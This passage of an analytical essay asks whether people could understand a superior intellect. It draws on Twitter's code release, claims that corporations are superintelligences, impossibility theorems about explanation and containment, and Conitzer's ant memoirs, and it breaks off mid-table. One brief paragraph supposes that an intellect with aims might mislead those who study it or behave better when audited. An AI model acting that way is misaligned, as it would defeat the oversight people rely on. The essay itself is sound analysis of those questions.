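If secrecy were the main obstacle, publishing the code should have helped a lot. Twitter, now X, tried this on 31 March 2023. Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard system of the kind most large platforms use.

Twitter had left out the trained models and the data used to train them, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. The code therefore contained the procedure for learning how to rank tweets but not what the system had learned. Nobody outside the company could run it to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular user. Twitter suggested training the models on simulated data. This would be a useful exercise for engineers, but the resulting models would reproduce the behaviour of simulated users. As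 Narayanan points out, two systems that learn from the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two that use the same method on different data.

Twitter also withheld the code for training its detectors for most kinds of rule-breaking tweets, in case people used it to evade detection. This was a significant gap because platforms increasingly respond to borderline posts by quietly showing them to fewer people.

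Twitter's most useful disclosure was the weights in its engagement formula, which it published separately from the code. Narayanan believed no major platform had done this before. The system gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet as uninteresting, so users who learned this could improve their feeds by spending some time telling Twitter what they didn't want. The formula also appeared to leave out whether someone would pause over a tweet while scrolling, a measure that tends to favour trashy material people can't help looking at. Twitter kept the weights apart from the code because it adjusted them often, and it had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

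Readers of the code found that the system favoured paying subscribers by multiplying the scores of their tweets by between two and four. The number of people who saw a tweet didn't necessarily rise by the same factor, because the effect depended on where the tweet would have ranked without the boost. If it would have been at the top of a follower's feed, doubling its score changes nothing. If it would have been just too far down for most followers to reach, doubling its score might bring it to hundreds of people, some of whom would retweet it to hundreds more. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute article, only Twitter could know the true effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

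Reports on a later release of X's code need similar caution. *X exposes algorithm secrets*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, relays VentureBeat's conclusion that a post must attract clicks and replies within its first half-hour to have a chance of reaching a wide audience. This is a second-hand interpretation of code rather than a measurement of what happened to real posts. It may be right, but a company that changed its posting schedule because of it would be acting on evidence not much better than the folk theories of Facebook users.

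Although Twitter released code under Elon Musk, it also dismissed the team that worked on algorithmic transparency and all but closed the data service that outside researchers had used to observe the platform. Writing in 2023, Narayanan saw some hope in voluntary partnerships between companies and universities, and in the auditing requirements of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. If auditors could make a company reveal the results of its A/B tests, outsiders would learn much more about subscribers' reach than they did from the code.

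### What would remain hidden from someone with full access

Companies could easily remove much of the opacity. Without releasing any code, they could publish the signals their ranking systems use, what they count as engagement and how much weight they give to each reaction. Narayanan doubts that this would help their competitors, because the companies already discuss their methods openly at conferences. But they rarely publish findings on how those methods affect people. In 2023 he knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms.

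The trained models are a harder case because of the privacy problem, but a company's own staff can already run them. They can change one detail of a post and see how its score changes. This is a reasonable way to investigate a particular decision, even if nobody has worked out what the model's internal numbers represent.

However, much of what people want to know about platforms, such as whether a post will spread, depends on both the ranking system and what millions of users do, and each affects the other. Narayanan shows this with a simulation in which users pass on what they see with a fixed probability. He runs it twice on the same network with the same rules. Purely by chance, the post reaches far more people in one run than in the other and travels through a different part of the network. Someone who knew all the code of this small program still couldn't predict how far the post would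 go.

Small interventions can have similarly surprising effects. In another of his simulations, a post normally reaches most of the network. Making users 10% less likely to see it hardly changes this, but making them 20% less likely cuts its reach to about a tenth. The exact figures depend on how he set up the simulation, but an engineer who had tried only the smaller reduction could easily be wrong about the effect of the larger one.

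Evidence from real networks supports the same conclusion. In 2016, researchers tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get from its content and information about its author. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, and it did hardly better than a model that ignored the content. Better methods might explain more, but some of the uncertainty comes from things that no one at the company could look up, such as who will open the app in the next ten minutes.

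Platforms could still be understood in the way that traffic is. Nobody can predict the path of every car in a city, but traffic engineers know a lot about what causes jams, including that a new road sometimes slows everyone down. Researchers are some way from comparable knowledge of social media. Narayanan blames immature methods and a lack of access, and the companies could quickly fix only the second.

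The effects of a platform on a whole society are even harder to establish. An A/B test works only if the two groups do not influence each other. Suppose Facebook wanted to know whether its feed had made a country's politics angrier, and gave half of the country's users a calmer feed for a year. Politicians write for both halves, and people in one group talk to people in the other, so any anger that the ordinary feed encouraged would reach the calmer group too. The two groups might end up equally angry even if the feed had a large effect.

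Narayanan concludes that measuring such harms is impossible even in theory. That seems slightly too strong, because a company could in principle give different feeds to whole countries and compare the results. But there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and their citizens read one another's posts. Even with complete access to the system, the engineers could be left with a handful of cases and several reasonable explanations for each.

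## Is a platform a fair stand-in for a superior intellect?

Facebook's engineers have trouble explaining their system, but this is evidence about greater minds only if the platform resembles such a mind in the relevant ways. Several writers think the platform is one. In their view, large organisations are already superhuman intelligences, and people have lived among them for centuries.

### Firms, states and markets

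John Naughton, a columnist for The Observer, called corporations "definitely super-intelligent" because the collective IQ of their employees dwarfs that of ordinary people and often of governments. He added that they outlive humans and pursue one overriding aim, to maximise shareholder value, whatever the damage to society. His example was Facebook, whose aim he illustrated with a statement written in 2016 by Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive. The appeal to IQ is weak because an IQ score compares one person with others, and adding up employees' scores doesn't produce a score for their company.

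The novelist Charles Stross prefers the term "slow AIs" for corporations. According to Boing Boing (2017), he told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations show what happens when people build "machines" to pursue one kind of growth above all moral considerations. He thought technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally run.

*Emergences* (Hillis, 2019) comes closest to claiming that society might fail to recognise a superior intellect. Danny Hillis, an inventor and computer scientist, thinks that corporations and nation states have developed goals of their own that no longer match those of their founders, owners, staff or customers. For example, he says that nobody at Facebook decided to encourage conspiracy theory groups, and that the groups grew out of its business model. He doubts that many people perceive that organisations have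 such goals, because they expect an artificial intelligence to look like the golem, the man-made creature of Jewish legend. He also grants that these corporate and national intelligences may be "very dumb" in some ways.

Hillis argues that no individual can control such a system, citing a principle of cybernetics called Ashby's law of requisite variety. In his version, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. But a controller only has to respond to the changes that matter for its purpose, so his argument doesn't rule out more limited control. A thermostat has far fewer states than the air in a room, but it can still control the temperature. A regulator could likewise stop a company from selling a dangerous toy without following everything the company does. The law also doesn't show that people can't understand such a system, since a person can understand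 a hurricane without being able to control it.

The economist Glen Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a 2025 talk described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they can do things that individual humans can't. One of his examples is the Kaizen system in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step without having to understand the whole car.

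However, Weyl's definition of intelligence for technological systems is mainly about whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. A system could do this without outperforming a person at anything, so he and Bostrom are partly talking about different things.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a more careful comparison in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), describing markets and bureaucracies as much older cousins of large language models, the software behind chatbots. In their later essay *AI as Social Technology*, they explain that all these systems make a complicated world manageable by throwing most of the detail away. A baker can learn from a price that wheat has become scarce without learning whether the cause was a drought or a war. But Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets, bureaucracies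 or current AI systems have anything that deserves to be called intentions. People who cite them to support the idea that society already lives under superior minds take the comparison further than they do.

### What a group can and cannot add

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, sets out his three forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and is especially good at tasks that its members can split up and work on at the same time. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

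Bostrom counts a system as a collective superintelligence only if its performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A company that exists today is a current cognitive system, so no existing company can qualify. Naughton could fairly reply that this is only a matter of definition. The more interesting question is whether people who join together think better than any of them could alone, or just get more done.

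Groups do better than individuals on many tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments going back to the 1920s, and groups did better in most of them. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved far more logical and spatial puzzles than individuals did. On the two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. Part of the groups' advantage may therefore come from members catching one another's mistakes. A 1952 study of problems like twenty questions found that groups beat individuals, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These studies used small groups and simple puzzles, and a company with tens of thousands of employees might behave differently.

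Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that whether a corporation can stand in for a superior intellect depends on whether the work can be divided. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can design different parts. But suppose a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers were good at it. It could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but her thousands of colleagues would not have helped her much, and the world champion would have beaten her. In chess, Kasparov once beat a large team of people who cooperated over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to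 invent general relativity.

A group can still improve on its members by collecting their ideas and choosing the best. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*. Each person proposes one idea, with an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Miles reported that the best idea averaged 107 with two people, roughly 125 with a hundred and 135 with a thousand. These numbers are too low for a standard deviation of 20, which would give about 111, 150 and 165. Either way, the gains shrink quickly as the group grows. With the corrected figures, the first hundred people raise the best idea's average score by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. All seven billion people on earth would reach about 228.

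Even this is optimistic, as Miles says, because real people tend to have the same good ideas and overlook the same things. The simulation also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. If a brilliant plan looks like a mistake to everyone in charge, they will reject it. A company's strategy is therefore limited by what its decision-makers can recognise as good, even if someone on the staff could devise a better one.

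Facebook can partly escape that limit because the results of an A/B test can lead it to adopt a design that all its employees thought was a bad idea. This works for questions that an experiment can answer in a few weeks, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to buy a rival or enter a new country, which a company can do only once.

A single brain cell understands nothing, but billions of them together produced general relativity, so a system can think better than its parts. A reader's comment on the AISafety.info article suggests that people, if organised cleverly enough, might emulate a greater mind in the same way. This is a possible objection to the whole argument, and nothing in Yudkowsky's or Miles's examples rules it out. But people exchange ideas through meetings and memos, which carry far less information than the connections within a brain, and nobody has yet found a way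 to organise ten thousand average physicists into an Einstein.

### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky also points out that a person can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. An unsigned comment below the AI Impacts article gives the example of a company whose share price rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. By contrast, a chess player who thinks she has found a mistake by a modern engine should assume that she has missed something, unless she is exceptionally strong.

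This is a reasonable argument, but visible mistakes do not prove that a system is inferior overall. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, does not understand every position better than every human. Yet its rating is over 800 points above the highest any human has reached. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise argues that even the most capable AI systems may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

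Stockfish makes mistakes too, but it has an overwhelming record of wins. Companies have no similar record in strategy, and according to Arbital, they are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Their mistakes alone are weak evidence against their being superior minds, but together with their ordinary record, they give us good reason to doubt it.

### The company and its software

Miles simplified his argument by assuming that corporations do not use AI, but this leaves out much of what makes Facebook interesting. Writers who call Facebook superintelligent usually mean the company, with its staff, money and machines, while people who complain that nobody understands it often mean the ranking system, which is only software. The two resemble a superior intellect in different ways, and it is easy to make the mistake of attributing the most impressive features of both to a single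 mind.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives another reason for caution. He was responding to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligent AI is really a picture of unchecked capitalism. Alexander agreed that corporations and future AI systems might both pursue a goal without caring about everything else that people value, but he denied that this likeness could settle whether the fear was justified. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, he noted, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. The same caution applies to the platform argument. Even if platforms and superior minds are both hard to understand, the reasons may differ.

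The reasons do seem to differ. The company is opaque largely because it is secretive, has lost track of its own history and divides its work among thousands of people. Brad DeLong, an economic historian, argues in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) that scale, impersonality and abstract rules make markets and bureaucracies opaque too. If a citizen cannot find out why an office refused her a permit, the cause may be only a badly designed form.

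The ranking system is a better match, because it relies on numbers that no engineer can fully translate into words. *AI as Social Technology* describes a similar problem in language models, whose internal summaries of text may not line up with any human concept. But a system can be opaque without being clever, as Globus was. We might also be unable to understand a superior intellect's reasons even after somebody had put them into words.

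The ranking system is also narrow, and could not write a letter or plan a holiday. The company is much broader, because it can hire lawyers, engineers and psychologists. But as Miles points out, specialisation makes a group broad without lifting it far above its best member in each field. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be as broad as the company and more able than it in almost all of those fields.

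The ranking system and the company work at very different speeds. The ranking system orders posts in the moment it takes someone to open the app, while the company took about two years to cut the heavy weight it had given to reshares in 2018. Miles compares a corporation to a computer disk sent by post, which can carry a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A company can do a lot of thinking in a month, but it can't react in a minute. If a machine could do both, and thought even a thousand times as fast as a person, it would get through almost three years of thought in a day. Studying Facebook's software gives us little idea of what that would be like, because the software reacts quickly but the company, which is slow, does all the planning.

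It is harder to say whether the ranking system or the company has aims. The ranking system tries to maximise a score that staff have defined, and there is no sign that it has any other aim. The company has an official aim, but it is less single-minded than Naughton makes it sound. Executives worry about their own legal liability, and Arbital points out that the people who took the greatest legal risks for a company would not receive all of the benefit. Hillis may be right that the results match nobody's intentions, but the same is true of a traffic jam, and we do not infer that a traffic jam has intentions of its own.

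An intellect with aims might have a reason to mislead people who study it. Facebook's lawyers may resist an investigation, but its ranking system will not behave better because an auditor is watching. Studying ranking systems therefore can't show us how hard it would be to understand a mind that did not want us to understand it.

Finally, a ranking system cannot explain itself. It gives a post a score, and a user who wants to know why must ask the company or guess. A superior intellect that could talk might teach far better than any human. It could work out what a particular student had misunderstood, invent an example to fix it and keep trying without getting tired. People might then understand it much better than they understand Facebook, even though it was much cleverer, in which case the platform argument is too pessimistic.

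But the same ability could make things worse, because an intellect that was good at explaining might give people explanations that were satisfying but untrue. *AI as Social Technology* imagines an official who asks a chatbot how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to making ball bearings. The answer might be plausible and detailed even if no senior official had ever considered the question. The platform argument is too optimistic here, because a user who finds Facebook baffling at least knows that she does not understand it, whereas the official might wrongly think that he understood how the strategy applied.

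Someone who reasons from platforms to superior minds could thus be wrong in either direction, and we can't tell which from the platforms themselves.

### What we can learn from platforms

Platforms are much better evidence of how publics and governments treat powerful systems they do not understand. For that purpose, the system need not be a mind or be cleverer than the people who depend on it.

Farrell and Shalizi take an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it themselves. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into a poorer lot to raise its grade. Farmers suspected the owners of stealing from them, but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. They could easily have understood the trick, but they lacked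 a clear account of it that could bring enough people together.

Governments can fail in a similar way even when they run the system themselves. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, and the central authorities took crops based on these figures. More than 30 million people starved to death, as *AI as Social Technology* recounts. Officials had reasons to inflate the figures their superiors relied on. A society can evidently suffer a catastrophe by trusting a system it does not understand, even when no superior intellect is involved.

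Corporations are a more hopeful precedent, since governments have often managed to restrain them. In *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, Naughton notes that corporations have existed since about 1600 and treats their history as a guide to living with superintelligent machines. But governments have had four centuries to learn from that history, and Miles thinks they can control corporations partly because corporations react so slowly. Governments' record with corporations may therefore overstate how prepared they are for something that can act faster than they do.

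## Is there a limit in principle to what a lesser mind can understand of a greater one?

Several writers have looked to logic, computer science and physics for a proof that a lesser mind could never fully understand a greater one. In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes Yudkowsky's point that people who call something impossible may mean that someone has proved it impossible from stated axioms, or may only mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims to show impossibility in the first sense.

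### Copies and summaries

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) bases one argument on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so he concludes that no human could ever fully understand those minds.

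Suppose the greater mind has three switches, each either up or down, and the lesser mind has only two. The greater mind then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and the lesser mind has 2 × 2 = 4. If the lesser mind uses its own states to stand for those of the greater one, at least two of the eight must look the same to it, so it can't always tell which state the greater mind is in. With 30 switches against 20, each state of the lesser mind would have to stand for about a thousand states of the greater one on average.

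The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out a complete copy. Suppose the three switches steer a cart, which turns left if at least two of them are up and right otherwise. The lesser mind needs only one of its two switches to record which way the cart will turn. Physicists treat gases in much the same way. Pressure and temperature leave out almost everything about the individual molecules, but *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) points out that thermodynamics can predict how a gas will expand without following every particle.

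Li adds that a summary like this works only if what it includes is enough to determine what happens next. If all three switches flip at every step, the cart alternates between left and right, and anyone who has seen one turn can predict the rest. But suppose up-up-down changes to up-up-up, while down-up-up changes to down-down-down. Both patterns send the cart left now, but only the first sends it left again next, so an observer who knows only that the cart is turning left can't predict what it will do. Whether a lesser mind can follow a greater one therefore depends on whether the details it leaves out affect what it wants to know, and we can't find that out by counting states.

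Yampolskiy also applies the counting argument to explanations. To be useful, an explanation has to be shorter than a full description of the system. But no method can shorten every possible message without losing information, since there are eight sequences of three binary digits and only four of two. He imagines a bank's software that considers a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A list of all hundred, with their weights, would tell a rejected applicant very little. If the bank named only the two most important, it would leave out the other 98, which also affected the decision.

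The applicant might be satisfied to learn that the bank would have approved her loan had she earned £3,000 more. This may be exactly true, and she can act on it. It wouldn't show whether the software treats people like her unfairly, so a regulator would need a different explanation, but neither of them needs one that covers everything.

Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation cannot be both accurate and understandable. This is too strong, and one of his own examples counts against it. In the example, a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A decent player could follow the whole explanation if the opponent has few possible replies. Yampolskiy also notes that people can't explain how they recognise faces, and thinks the limit applies to all sufficiently complex intelligences. If he is right, the limit is not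 specific to lesser minds trying to understand greater ones.

Yampolskiy's comparison with children is more persuasive. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together in the mother's tummy. He thinks a superintelligence would have to simplify at least as much for adults. But the answer the child hears is simplified rather than false, unlike the story about the stork, and she can build on it later. A superintelligence might similarly give adults a simplified but true account, although they would not grow up to understand the full one.

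### Machines with too little memory

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments compares people with simple computing machines. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can check whether a password contains a digit, but it can't check whether the brackets in a formula match if they can be nested to any depth. It would have to keep count of the open brackets, and a machine with ten states can't keep track of eleven different totals. A machine that can also add notes to a pile and remove them can do this. Computer scientists have arranged machines in a hierarchy in which each level can recognise patterns that the levels below it can't. Yampolskiy suggests that people are on a lower level than a superintelligence would be.

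Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people and a superintelligence would be on the same level. Alan Turing observed that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber who follows instructions strictly can in effect do the work of any computer. Fox argues that a superintelligence could only get the same answers faster, because known physics gives no way to compute anything that Turing's idealised computer could not. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore that people would fail in practice, which is plausible but is not a limit in principle.

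He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Under this theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has statements that can't be proved or disproved within it. Yampolskiy treats an AI's decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But if a statement has no proof in a given system, a superintelligence can't find one there either, so the theorem gives no information about how its understanding differs from ours.

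### A theorem about software as capable as oneself

Arthur Charlesworth, of the University of Richmond, has tried to establish a limit more rigorously. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) explains why Gödel's theorem does not apply to human thought. It would apply only if people never made mistakes and reasoned solely by formal rules. People contradict themselves all the time without coming to believe everything, whereas in a formal system of this kind a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including that 0 = 1.

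Charlesworth's own result, the comprehensibility theorem, does not assume that anyone is infallible. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) states it in terms of halting problems, the problems of determining whether a given program will ever stop. These can be extremely hard. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that it would never stop.

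Suppose a mathematician is studying software that tries to solve halting problems. Roughly, the theorem is that if she can prove certain things about the software's correctness, she can also prove that it is less capable than she is, because she can settle a halting problem that it can't. So she cannot prove those things about software that settles every halting problem she can. Such software would include a perfect simulation of her own mind and, presumably, a superintelligence.

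Charlesworth concludes from a related theorem that either no computer program can accurately simulate human thought or people have a blind spot about any program that does. He applies this to any finite group of people as well as to individuals. This makes it more relevant to societies than most arguments about the limits of a single brain, which leave open what many people could understand together.

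However, the theorem rules out only a particular kind of general proof about the software, and the mathematician might still understand any number of its answers. Charlesworth connects proof to understanding through the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. By this standard, a doctor who knows a great deal about livers but can't write a program that accurately simulates one doesn't understand livers. Charlesworth's 2014 article leaves the word "understand" out of the theorem for clarity. A superintelligence would face the same limit in reasoning about itself, so it would be odd to treat the limit as a sign of an inferior mind.

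### Could a general test for superintelligence exist?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They relied on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

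A program could search for an odd perfect number and, if it finds one, start running a superintelligence. A perfect number equals the sum of the smaller whole numbers that divide it, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Charlesworth lists the question of whether any odd number is perfect among well-known unsolved problems. A detector that could tell whether any given program would ever run a superintelligence would have to answer this question. It would also have to solve any other halting problem that somebody put in place of the search, and Turing proved that no procedure can solve them all.

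But nobody needs a test that works on every possible program. As Fox emphasises, Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular program is superintelligent. For example, we can read a program that adds up a shopping bill and establish that it is not.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues give to support their view now illustrates the opposite point well. Among all very simple programs of a given size, a "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the best known program with five working states dated from 1989 and took 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might have beaten it, because nobody had proved that they would never stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that no other program of that size beats the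 1989 one. The problem is still undecidable in general, and programs with six states are much harder.

Fox also objects that intelligence depends partly on speed, though he offers this as a conjecture. He asks how impressed people would have been by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, however long it takes. If we ask only whether the program that looks for an odd perfect number will start its superintelligence within an hour, we can run it for an hour and see, though doing so might be dangerous. Fox does not show that a general test exists. But a society that wondered whether a superintelligence had arrived would be judging a few actual machines, and it could watch what they did as well as read their code.

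### The energy a brain can use

Li, who works at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, derives a limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a tiny amount of heat, so a mind with a limited supply of energy can process only so much information in a given time. Li infers that every mind has a limit on how complex a change it can take in as a single step, and calls this limit its "Intelligence Horizon". A superintelligence with far more energy might grasp in one step the movements of a trillion molecules, which people could only simulate.

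The physics is sound, but the limit it implies is far above human understanding. Li gives the brain's power as about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's principle would allow a brain to erase up to about 7 × 10^21 bits per second with that power. The text of a long novel takes up about ten million bits, so a person could read hundreds of trillions of novels every second before reaching this limit. Something else about the way brains work must limit us long before heat does, and we can't learn from Landauer's principle what it is or whether teaching could overcome it.

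Li also accepts that a mind can reach a complex idea through a series of steps that are each simple enough for it, so the horizon is a barrier only where no such series exists. Li's main evidence is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which experts at first dismissed as a mistake. Their reaction shows that they missed the point of the move at first, but it doesn't rule out a series of steps that could have led them to it.

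### Concepts that a mind cannot form

We can learn little from these arguments about the limits of an actual human brain. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn approached the question through biology. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that people can. Human brains also evolved, so it would be surprising if nothing were closed to us. McGinn thought that the link between the brain and consciousness was closed to us. We learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observing it, and he thought that neither method could give us a concept that connects them.

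McGinn may be right that some things are closed to us, but it is very hard to identify one. A long failure to solve a problem doesn't prove much, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. His critics also point out that monkeys don't wonder about algebra, whereas people can at least ask how a brain produces experience. That doesn't guarantee we could understand the answer, but it does make our position look different from the monkeys'.

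In a worse case, people could not even state the question. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, explores this through imaginary memoirs in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had been able to make humans serve them. In one memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, because ants have a use for both. Then a disease kills the colonies, and the humans have no cure because they have never studied disease. The ants could not have told them to, since they have no concept of infection.

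Giving the humans more freedom does not solve the problem. When their reward is the satisfaction of killing anteaters, they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they can't forbid it in advance or understand it afterwards. In another memoir, the humans may only do what ants would recognise. They steer fungus-infected ants away from the nest, but they may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

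Unlike the ants, people can ask for help that they couldn't specify themselves. Someone who has never heard of antibiotics can still ask a doctor to cure her by whatever means works, because she knows there may be treatments she hasn't heard of. Conitzer considers a similar idea in a memoir where a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood more. But the council members disagree about how to interpret the ants, and he doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would be very different creatures. A request to "make things better" would also leave most of the decision to the greater mind, whereas a patient who says "cure me" has a fairly clear idea of health.

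The memoirs vividly convey what it would be like to be a lesser mind in this position, but they do not show that people would be in it. Conitzer assumes that the superintelligence is to us roughly as we are to ants. He considers the reply that language and culture let human understanding keep growing, and finds it more plausible than the idea that humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence. But he sees no good reason to be confident that nothing important lies beyond us. He mentions quantum physics, which people still find deeply unintuitive after a century, as possible evidence that something does. This example is weaker than it looks, because physicists can explain a great deal with quantum theory, extend it to new cases and say where it stops working, which is most of what comprehension requires.

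### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view from McGinn. He thinks people are "universal explainers", who could in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this to the universality of computers. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, Deutsch thinks a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people but could not have a kind of understanding that is closed to them. People could also use technology to make up much of the difference in speed and memory.

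Yampolskiy notes that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. Writing partly makes up for this limit. Hardly anyone can multiply 4,738 by 6,251 in their head, but most adults can do it on paper, because each step involves only a few digits and the paper stores the rest. People also learn to treat a complicated thing as a single item. A beginner at chess has to work out where each piece can move, while an experienced player sees a familiar attack at a glance.

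This is a good answer to the claim that short-term memory sets a fixed limit on human understanding, but it does not establish that people are universal. A person who carried out a chess engine's calculations on paper would produce its moves but might not understand any of them, so being able to follow every program does not mean being able to understand every explanation. It is also hard for people to tell whether their own way of thinking is universal. Someone who could write any whole number might believe that their system covered every number until they needed to write a half.

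Even if Deutsch is right, people do not have unlimited time. Suppose a chess engine chooses a move after examining a billion positions, and a person wants to check its work at one position per second. At eight hours every day, this would take about 95 years. If the move can't be explained in a way that takes much less time to follow than this check, no individual will ever understand it, whatever is possible in principle. A thousand people could share the work and finish in about five weeks, but each would see only a thousandth of it. To understand the move, they would still need a summary short enough for one of them to follow.

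The move might have a short explanation that none of them has noticed. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out infinitely many combinations of whole numbers without checking them one by one. A society facing a superior intellect would therefore want to know how many of that intellect's decisions have explanations that people could learn in a reasonable time. We can't work that out from Deutsch's argument or the impossibility theorems.

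### Predicting the result without the moves

People may not need to understand a greater mind in detail to know what to expect from it. The chess novice was sure that the engine would win but did not know how, a state that Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. He named it after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who saw how hard it is to write characters much cleverer than their author. If the novice could predict the engine's every move without a computer's help, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the engine.

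Suppose the novice can guess the engine's next move correctly half the time, which would be impressive. If her guesses are independent, her chance of predicting all the engine's moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion. She could still be 99% sure that the engine will win, because many different games end that way. Some single moves are also easy to predict. If she leaves her queen where the engine can take it for nothing, the engine will probably take it.

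To make this kind of prediction, the novice has to know that the engine is stronger than she is and what it is trying to do. If someone had secretly set it to lose as quickly as possible, she would be confidently wrong. She also has to be able to describe the result. She can predict checkmate because she knows what it is. Conitzer's ants might have known that humans were far more capable than ants and liked to kill anteaters, but they could not have predicted the farms.

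## Can a weaker judge tell that another mind is stronger?

The novice could be confident of losing only because she already knew the engine was the stronger player. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, doubted that people can recognise a mind stronger than their own. He wrote that no man can see over his own height, meaning that we see in another person only as much as we have in ourselves. Somebody of very low intelligence, he thought, will notice only a great thinker's weaknesses.

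The comparison with colour works against Schopenhauer. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He marks the inside of the sock she calls red, shuffles the two behind his back and asks her to pick it out again. Someone guessing would get this right ten times in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. If she does it, he has very good reason to believe that she sees a difference he can't.

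Schopenhauer was not consistent about this either. He also complained that people take a display of intelligence as an insult, which they could not do without noticing it. Perhaps people notice superior minds but judge them badly, a weaker claim that psychologists have studied.

### Clever leaders and the people who rate them

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed a mathematical model of how people's intelligence affects their influence in a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) describes the model in stages and tests it. In the simplest version, people follow whoever seems best at solving problems, so more intelligence always increases influence, though by less and less.

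A second version adds something like Schopenhauer's difficulty. It assumes that people can understand a leader up to about 16 IQ points above them, which is one standard deviation on the scale Simonton used. A third version also subtracts the people who are cleverer than the leader, because they may challenge her. For a group with an average IQ of 100, it gives these results:

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who can follow her | Members cleverer than her | Difference (percentage points) |
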